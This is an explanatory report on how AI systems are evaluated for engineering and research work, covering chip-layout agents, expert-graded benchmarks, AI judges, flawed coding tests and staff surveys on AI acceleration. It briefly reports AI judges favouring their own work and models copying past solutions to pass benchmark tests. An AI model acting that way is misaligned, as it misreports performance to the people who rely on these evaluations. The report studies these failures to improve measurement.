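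The public tests make it unlikely that AlphaChip generally produces better layouts than experts or well-tuned older methods, but they don't rule out that it does so on Google's own chips.

### What use in production shows

Google's other argument is that it uses the method. Communications of the ACM quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that AlphaChip's "superhuman chip layouts are used in hardware around the world". Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits the method with a role in four generations of Google's AI chips. That page promotes Ricursive, a company Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded. The chip maker MediaTek announced in 2024 that it would use AlphaChip.

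If these accounts are right, manufacturers have built chips with AlphaChip's layouts, a test that none of the public comparisons include. This shows that the layouts, with whatever changes engineers made, were good enough to use, but not that they were better than the alternatives. Suppose a team produces one AlphaChip layout and one human layout for every block, finishes both and keeps the better one. If AlphaChip wins a fifth of the time and each chip has 20 blocks, nearly every chip will contain at least one AlphaChip layout, even though the human experts win four times as often.

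Continued use is some evidence that the tool is worth using, but the reason may be that it saves engineers' time, not that its layouts are better. To show more than that, Google would have to publish the final measures for every layout it considered for each block, including the rejected ones, and say how much engineers changed by hand.

### Agents that design whole processors

Recent AI agents handle much more of chip design than macro placement. Design Conductor, built by the company Verkor, received a 219-word description of a simple processor and worked for 12 hours without human help. It wrote the processor's logic in a hardware description language, tested it, and ran OpenROAD to produce a layout file. The description specified a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and the finished layout reached 1.48 GHz.

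The agent checked the logic by running programs on a simulation of its processor and comparing every result with that of Spike, a program that simulates how processors of this type should behave. In one test, the third value written to the processor's registers was wrong. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and carried it out instead of discarding it.

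A comparison like this can find errors only in situations that the test programs produce. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, make the same point about AI-generated designs in general. Chip companies take this problem seriously because they can't correct a manufactured chip. Krishna and colleagues note that verification is often estimated to account for more than half of a chip project's cost.

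The published evidence for this processor ends at the second stage, a finished layout, which the chip-layout agent of Li, Chen and colleagues also reached with its encryption circuit. The 1.48 GHz clock rate is calculated. The layout uses ASAP7, so no factory could manufacture it without redoing the physical design for a real process. Krishna and colleagues compare the processor's benchmark score with that of a real Intel chip from 2011, but the processor's score can only come from simulation and the calculated clock rate. They say they will release the logic and scripts, which would let others repeat the layout.

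The task may also have been easier than it looks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that some in the industry pointed out that the underlying AI models may have seen open designs for similar processors in training. The newer version of the system designed a more unusual chip in 80 hours, an accelerator for a recent method of compressing an AI model's working memory. This makes copying a less likely explanation, but the paper still describes the system's ability as "concept to layout", not as producing working silicon.

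Other researchers have tested agents' logic more thoroughly. In *CHIA* (2026), Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues had agents improve an existing human-designed processor. The modified processor ran a standard benchmark suite, more than 25 trillion instructions in total, without errors. It also met its clock-rate and area limits in both open and commercial design kits. This is much stronger evidence that the logic is correct, but the agents only had to improve a working design.

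Another option is to load the logic onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that used this method to extend a simple processor, while a person set the goals and approved the work. The worker agents ran 115 simulations and prepared 40 versions for the FPGA, but ran only four on the board. An FPGA runs the logic on physical hardware, so it can reveal errors that a short simulation misses. But its wiring, speed and power consumption differ from those of a custom chip, so it provides almost no evidence about the custom chip's layout.

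*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, December 2025) reported that agents based on language models had yet to take an industrial-grade chip through to manufacturing without human help. The processor results from 2026 described here don't change that. To go further, a developer would have to redo such a processor design for a commercial process, have it manufactured and measure the chips.

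## Engineering documents graded by experts

Software can finish a chip layout and measure the result, but no program can fully grade a memo about a cost estimate or a review of another engineer's drainage plan. Judging such *deliverables*, the files or objects an engineer hands over, takes people who do that work for a living. Evaluators can ask an expert which of two deliverables is better without revealing who made them. They can also have experts write a rubric and check the work against each criterion, or ask the person responsible for a project whether they would accept the work.

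Different ways of grading the same document can give different results. A cable schedule might be better than a colleague's version and meet 29 of 30 criteria, but the engineer who has to sign it could still refuse because one cable is too small.

### Blind comparison with a professional's version

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. For a public set of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 the top figure had reached 70.9%, which Arora (2025)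 examines in *GDPVAL*.

More recent rankings compare models with one another instead of with professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo score of 1866 and Muse Wonder Full second with 1857. Elo is a rating system from chess, and under its standard formula a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

None of these figures is specific to engineering. GDPval includes engineers, and an industrial engineer who worked on it described redesign tasks that involved precise drawings and shortening walking distances. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates vary widely between occupations and are low for every model in some. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, so a win rate for industrial engineers on that set depends on five tasks, however many people compare the results. The tasks also leave out proprietary software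 and discussions with colleagues, which both take up much of an engineer's week.

Graders reward presentation as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher overall than GPT-5. Claude was strongest on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that mainly told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors raised its win rate by five percentage points. A firm that needs structural calculations would probably weigh these qualities differently.

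Comparing a deliverable with a professional's doesn't establish whether it is usable or safe. When other experts rated the deliverables that had lost for GPT-5, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", meaning the work was harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so nearly 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. The real share could be higher, because nobody rated the winning deliverables this way.

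Two experts grading the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. If there is a right answer, at least one of two differing verdicts must be wrong, so the graders' average error rate is at least 14.5%. Averaging many verdicts reduces the effect of these errors on the overall win rate, but a single verdict on one design is weak evidence.

### How Google built PLE

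Graders use a rubric to check whether work meets stated requirements, so they don't need another version to compare it with. Google's PLE, the source of the power-distribution job, applies rubrics to engineering on a larger scale than EngiBench did. It has 85 tasks: 30 in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. Each task comes with a project folder containing an average of about 61 files and as many as 207, including drawings, spreadsheets, e-mails and outdated revisions. The AI system has to work out which document applies. It has six hours, no internet access and no information about its score.

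Practising engineers recruited by Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data, wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one task, a colleague wants part of a cost estimate checked before it goes to a surety broker, who arranges a guarantee that the project will be completed. The system has to compare the estimate with three drainage sheets and a hydraulic report, apply the pricing rules, and write a memo with the corrected subtotal, $1,303,717.70.

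The rubrics for these tasks contain 21 yes-or-no items on average. Each item has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that the work earns. The subtotal has a weight of 10, and each presentation item has a weight of 1. The weights reduce the problem of tidy but wrong work but don't remove it. With a rubric of only that subtotal and ten presentation items, a neat memo with the wrong subtotal would score 50%.

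An engineer and an AI agent co-author each of the other 41 tasks. The engineer writes a brief, and the agent collects real documents and builds the project folder, a reference solution and a grading program. A second agent tries to solve the task, typically three times, without seeing the grader or the solution. If its average score is above a set limit, the first agent makes the task harder. An independent audit checks the reference answers, and Mercor's engineers review the whole package and make it harder where they can. Han and colleagues report that engineers earned an average of $4,663 for each task they wrote and $3,157 for each one they reviewed. That comes to about $335,000 for the benchmark.

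This process removes co-authored tasks that a strong model solves easily, so a score of 50% on PLE doesn't mean a system can do half of ordinary engineering work.

### A score for safety and cost

Two cable schedules can pass every check in the electrical code even though one costs over 20% more to install. A list of yes-or-no items gives both full marks. For most of the co-authored tasks, PLE therefore uses a formula that also rewards a better design:

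*s* = 0.4*p* + 0.6*GO*′

Here *p* is the share of all constraints that the design meets. *G* is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint, such as a limit on current, and 0 otherwise. Soft constraints, which concern documentation and conventions, affect only *p*. *O*′ measures the improvement over a naive design, which complies with the rules but is not optimised.

When the aim is low cost, the calculation starts from a lower bound, a cost that no compliant design can beat. *O* is this bound divided by the cost of the design, and

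*O*′ = (*O* − *O*ₙₐᵢᵥₑ) / (1 − *O*ₙₐᵢᵥₑ), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the bound is $100,000, the naive design costs $140,000 and the system's design costs $110,000. Then *O* is 100/110, or 0.909, and *O*ₙₐᵢᵥₑ is 100/140, or 0.714. The design has covered (0.909 − 0.714)/(1 − 0.714) = 0.68 of the distance between the naive design and the bound. If it meets all 30 of its constraints, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.81. These are the scores of some variations:

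| Design | *p* | *G* | *O*′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all 30 constraints, costs $110,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Misses two soft constraints, costs $110,000 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Meets all 30 constraints, costs $140,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Misses two constraints, one of them hard | 0.93 | 0 | any | 0.37 |

The formula stops a system from gaining marks by saving money on an unsafe design. However, a safe but expensive design scores only 0.03 more than one that breaks a safety limit, although a client could build only the safe one. A task's score is the average of the separately scored items in the deliverable. If half the items score 0.81 and half score 0.37, the task scores 0.59, and a reader can tell little from that score about whether anybody could use the package.

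### Most constraints met, most designs unusable

Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them in seven harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, scored highest, averaging 50.6%. Each task cost about $17 and took about 63 minutes. GPT-6 Astra reached 48.3% for about half the money, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 43.2%, while the four weakest models stayed below 7%. Opus 5.5 did best in civil engineering (69.9%) and worst in mechanical engineering (40.5%). The paper gives no score for human engineers, so it doesn't show how far the models are from a professional standard.

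On the co-authored tasks, the items Opus 5.5 produced met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% met every hard constraint.

As with the 20-step jobs, multiplication alone can explain a gap this large. A system that independently meets each of ten hard constraints 91% of the time meets all ten only 39% of the time. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that the model is worse at safety requirements than at others.

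Real constraints affect each other, though, so a correction to one can break another. 郑 (2026), in *91% ≈ 0%？*, a Chinese article about PLE, gives the example of moving a cable tray to avoid a clash, which makes the cables longer, so the voltage-drop calculation may no longer hold. In one PLE task, the system has to fit cable trays, power lines, cooling pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets. The grader for that task gives 0% for a single hard clash, however good the rest of the model is.

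A large improvement in safety can raise the combined score only slightly. Suppose a more cautious system spent $120,000 per design instead of $110,000, and this raised the share of items that meet every hard constraint from 41% to 80%. *O*′ would fall from 0.68 to 0.42, and the second part of the formula would rise only from 0.17 to 0.20 on average. The system would gain about three points for nearly doubling its share of usable designs, so an engineering firm should look at the share itself.

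Even knowing that share, the firm can't tell which items are good. Unless the errors are easy to spot, somebody has to check every item.

### Why agreement between AI judges isn't accuracy

Engineers wrote the rubrics for PLE, but an AI model, Opus 5.5, decides whether each deliverable meets them, including the deliverables it produced itself. To check these verdicts, Han and colleagues had three judges re-grade the work of Opus 5.5:

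| Judge in the second round | Same verdict on an item | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.7% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

The researchers also checked for self-preference, where a model favours its own work. On the rubric-graded tasks, replacing Opus 5.5 with Gemini 4 Argon as the judge raised Gemini's score by 3.6 points and Opus 5.5's by 1.3. This shifts the gap between them by 2.3 points on these tasks, or about 1.2 points on the whole benchmark, which is too little to change their order. But Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 2.3 points overall, and the paper doesn't report the same check for Astra.

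AI judges agree much less when they have to choose the better of two deliverables. The automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. The grader is based on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often when it judged strong OpenAI models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses an AI judge for GDPval tasks, three judge models agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons. Judges have less to decide when a criterion is specific, such as the exact subtotal a memo must contain.

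But high agreement doesn't make the verdicts right. If the engineer who wrote the rubric for the cost estimate had misread a drainage sheet, every judge would mark the wrong subtotal as correct. Judges can also share a weakness, such as accepting a memo's statement that all cables comply without opening the calculation. If they did this for 100 memos and ten of the statements were false, their agreement would be 100%, but they would be wrong about ten memos. Disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate, as with the GDPval graders, but even perfect agreement doesn't limit how high that rate could be. To measure accuracy, evaluators need answers they can trust, for example from engineers who re-mark a sample of the items or from deliberately planted errors.

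### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

In software, evaluators have compared an automatic test with the judgement of the people responsible for the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system writes a patch, which is a change to the code, to solve each problem, and a program runs tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the project.

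In an earlier study of 18 larger tasks, METR's own staff did the reviewing. METR (2026) instead recruited four maintainers from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who had written them. Most of these patches had passed the tests. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47, so some of their rejections must reflect chance, taste or changed standards.

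METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

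Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Strictly speaking, only the first kind are false passes. But maintainers have a practical reason to reject working code that is hard to read, because somebody will have to change it later. The same applies to a correct calculation that the next engineer can't follow.

METR warns against concluding that the models could not produce acceptable work. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after comments, as an engineer revises a drawing. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's standard from the start. For FrontierCode, the company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers build tasks and write rubrics for what they would merge (AI Beat,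 2026).

### Flawed tests that experts had approved

Automatic tests also reject good work. To prevent this in SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers independently vetted each problem before OpenAI included it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers later reviewed 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

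This seems to conflict with METR's study, in which maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of them. Both results can be true, because a patch that fails a flawed test may also be wrong. METR's sample is also small.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model found difficult. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500, but the audit left out 362 problems, so the real share may be higher. If each of the three original reviewers had independently missed 30% of the flaws, and one objection was enough to remove a problem, under 3% of the approved problems would be flawed even if half of the candidates had been. So the reviewers either missed far more than 30% each or tended to miss the same flaws.

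OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

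The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. Some models had taken solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

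PLE faces a similar risk because it selects co-authored tasks that an AI agent fails. The agent can fail a task because the grader is faulty, so the selection favours faulty tasks as well as hard ones. The audit and the engineers' review should remove many of the faulty tasks, but SWE-bench Verified shows that flaws can get past several experts. An independent group could re-examine the tasks that every strong model fails.

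### Research that its own experts rejected

Automatic tests can check very little of some kinds of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors. Each had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

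The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided a script that reproduced their results. A program that checked whether the code ran and the numbers matched would have found little wrong. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had tested their ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. One author objected that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model don't prove that none exists.

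The agents had also asked AI reviewers for comments. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the authors. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell whether this shows good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed with the experts just as often.

The study covers only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI system had written both and may have preferred their own approach. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly, but newer models might do better. Hiding the authorship alone wouldn't have made the verdicts reliable. When the same conference, NeurIPS, had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But these two papers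 scored 1 and 2, so they weren't borderline.

### What review can't find

Some errors aren't visible in the documents that reviewers judge. An engineer who read the plans for the toy robots in RoboBuilder would have had no reason to doubt the friction pins unless they knew how little torque the pins could hold. The redesigned stent looked better than the original until a fuller simulation included crimping. A reviewer can recalculate a cable's temperature from the drawings, but if the electrician later packs the tray with other cables, the insulation will age faster than calculated.

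The designer and the reviewer also tend to rely on the same information. If a survey puts an underground pipe two metres from its real position, both will approve a foundation that hits the pipe. A second reviewer with the same survey would also miss the mistake, which the crew would find when they dug. When faults take years to appear, reviewers may never hear about the ones they missed, so it is hard for them to learn how good their judgement is.

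Estimates of what AI systems save often assume that review is perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed tasks 90 times faster than professionals. But reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task. When they counted the time for review, and for a professional to redo the task whenever GPT-5's work was judged worse than a professional's, the process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise all inadequate work, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

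An evaluator can measure the share of errors a design review misses only by knowing which errors the documents contain. The SWE-bench Verified audit gives the share of approved problems that were flawed, not the share of flaws that reviewers missed. An evaluator could measure the share missed directly by planting errors in a set of drawings and counting how many a reviewer finds.

Two independent reviews of the same package give another estimate of how many errors it contains. Suppose one engineer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second engineer found eight of the first engineer's 12, or two-thirds. If the second engineer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are 15 in total. Together they found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if some errors are harder to see than others, because both reviewers then find the easy ones and miss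 the hard ones. It also leaves out errors that neither could have found, such as the misplaced pipe.

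## Experts' estimates of what a system could do

An engineer grading an AI system's cable schedule can inspect the schedule itself. If a client asks whether the same system could handle the electrical design of a whole hospital, which nobody has let it try, the engineer has no work to grade and has to estimate the system's ability.

Evaluators use experts' estimates when their tests are *saturated*, meaning that systems already solve nearly all of the tasks, or when nobody can reproduce the job in a test. Both problems arise with the work of building AI models. Developers closely watch whether models can do this work, because one that could might speed up AI progress dangerously. The job involves months of open-ended work with colleagues, so no short test resembles it much.

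### Staff surveys in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, included an "internal model use survey". The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is unusually well documented because METR saw the questions and described them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

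Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After that, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered the question.

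These answers can't show that the risk is very low. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%". The follow-up was also one-sided, because it could correct people who had overestimated the model but not those who had underestimated it. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of those conversations.

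The respondents also had an interest in the result. They read in the survey that their answers were a main input for deciding whether the model required "ASL-4", a stricter safety level, so a high answer could have created extra obligations for their employer. Staff who own shares have more at stake now that Anthropic is preparing to go public (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

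METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The survey contributed little to this conclusion. METR's review is also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

Anthropic has also polled staff on how much more productive AI makes them, though their interest in the product might push their estimates up. About 130 people answered a Slack poll about the Mythos model, and the typical estimate was that it made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely and guesses about 1.55 times. By October 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according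 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared these reports with internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company.

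Both figures could be right. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of its former time, which makes it only 1.8 times faster overall.

Anthropic's newer system cards make separate claims about replacing staff and about the pace of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. It adds that internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, which is the threshold at which the company's safety policy sets further requirements. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, estimates the acceleration at 1.88 times, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that 32 of the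 100 repeated fits behind this estimate reached 2 or more, so the estimate can't rule out that the company had passed the threshold.

A day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. So even though a measured trend was available, the decision depended on a judgement about systems that nobody had tested. Outsiders can't check much of this evidence, because in the public version of its assessment Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

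### Cooke's method

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to the answers of people who are better at estimating, instead of counting all answers equally. He described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, and analysts have used it to assess risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

Besides the target question, each expert answers a set of *calibration questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers fall into these ranges.

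The *calibration score* measures how well the results fit that pattern. Let *N* be the number of questions, *p*ᵢ the expected share of answers in range *i*, and *s*ᵢ the actual share. The analyst calculates

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and the score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least *D*. It is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse through bad luck.

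An expert could get a good calibration score by always giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards precision. The *information score* is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), averaged over the questions, where *r*ᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that range *i* covers. It is higher when the expert puts more of the probability in a small part of the scale. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

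Suppose two engineers answer ten calibration questions about AI systems, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, A always gives the values 25, 50 and 75, while B gives 40, 50 and 60. The four middle columns show how many true answers fall into each range:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
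| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 72% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 28% |

For A, *D* is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, which gives the calibration score of 0.83. B is three times as informative but too confident, because four of the ten answers fall outside B's ranges when only one should.

The target question might be how many serious errors a system would make in a hospital design. If expert A gives a 40% chance of more than three and expert B gives 5%, the weighted estimate is about 30%, compared with 22.5% for a plain average.

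Ten questions are very few, though. If one of the answers above B's 95% value had been just below it, B's calibration would have risen to 0.31 and B's weight to 54%. The weighted estimate would then have been 21%, below the plain average.

Performance weights nearly always look good on the questions that determined them, so a fair comparison needs other questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke took 33 professional studies, set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions, and tested them on the rest. Weighting beat a plain average in 26 of the studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information. It won because its estimates were much more precise, even though the plain average was better calibrated. An evaluator who mainly fears being confidently wrong about a dangerous ability might therefore still prefer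 the plain average.

The test questions in that comparison were also calibration questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the weights are valid for the target question. In established fields, analysts can choose calibration questions about quantities similar to the target. Someone who knows how often a type of pump has failed can probably give a useful estimate for a slightly different one. For AI systems, the obvious questions concern past benchmark scores, and experts who recall or guess those well may not be good at judging a months-long project. Questions about the system's work would be closer to the target, such as how many of 30 unpublished cable schedules it produced complied with the code, but they still don't test whether an expert can foresee what happens when the client changes the brief halfway through.

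### How accurate experts have been

METR's 2025 trial offers a rare comparison between people's estimates of AI's effect on their work and the measured effect. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

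These developers had done the tasks themselves, in projects they knew well. Anthropic's staff had a harder question, because they had to imagine what a new model could do with better tools in three months' time.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason, and these were often the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence on whether developers' estimates have become more accurate.

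Even estimates that are too high can put tasks in roughly the right order. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports that AI sped up tasks by 12% when developers had expected it to save them at least an hour, and by 5% otherwise. The developers may have known where AI would help, but tasks on which it could save an hour are also longer, and length alone might explain the difference.

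Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One reason could be that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

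Forecasts of benchmark results tend to err in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to forecast four results. Three were scores on standard AI benchmarks, and the fourth was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that the experts had on average given a probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, which AI systems did achieve, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

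In another of the institute's studies, most biology experts didn't expect AI to match a strong team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. An OpenAI model had matched such a team by April 2025, a few months after the experts answered. They might have avoided this mistake by looking at the latest model, though more general knowledge of virology wouldn't have helped.

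Specialists in AI progress have also been wrong. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, expected automation to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's figure of 1.9 times includes other causes, but METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would still make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

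People have overestimated how much AI helps them today and underestimated how quickly its scores would rise. An evaluator can't correct for both with a single adjustment. It is also unclear which error to expect for an engineering job, since nobody has collected forecasts of how AI systems would do on complete engineering projects and then had the systems carry them out.

### When an estimate adds to the scores

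People who have read the same benchmark results don't give independent estimates. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* estimates reduces the error as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, 16 estimates are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about two.

Experts' estimates mostly reflect the system's scores when the experts have barely used it, or when the question is so broad that they can rely only on a general impression. For example, someone who has had the model for a few days can answer "Could it replace an entry-level researcher?" only from a general impression. METR was especially sceptical of staff estimates of how much more a model could do with better tools when the staff had spent little time with it.

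An expert adds information by reporting something the tests didn't measure. For example, someone who has reviewed a hundred of a system's cable schedules may have noticed that it never asks for a missing drawing, which no benchmark score would show if every test came with complete drawings. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic described typical mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, and METR counted this among the material that gave it meaningful additional evidence of low risk. A list of mistakes is useful even if its author is bad at estimating probabilities, because others can judge whether those mistakes would matter in the job.

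METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity for forecasts, then returning to the same respondents later to compare the forecasts with what they report. An engineering firm would do better to ask its reviewers how many of the system's next 20 cable schedules will need rework than whether the system could design a hospital. The reviewers should write down their answers before they see any benchmark results, and the firm can count the reworked schedules a month later. If the reviewers' answers predict the count no better than the benchmark score does, the firm has little reason to trust their opinion on whether the system could design a hospital.

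## Controlled trials and workplace records

A firm can measure an AI system's performance on real jobs by counting how many of the system's cable schedules need rework. The risk is small because an engineer checks each schedule before anyone installs anything. For more dangerous work, evaluators can run a trial on a harmless version of the job, randomly choosing who may use AI. Where companies already use AI systems under supervision, evaluators can also study the records of that work.

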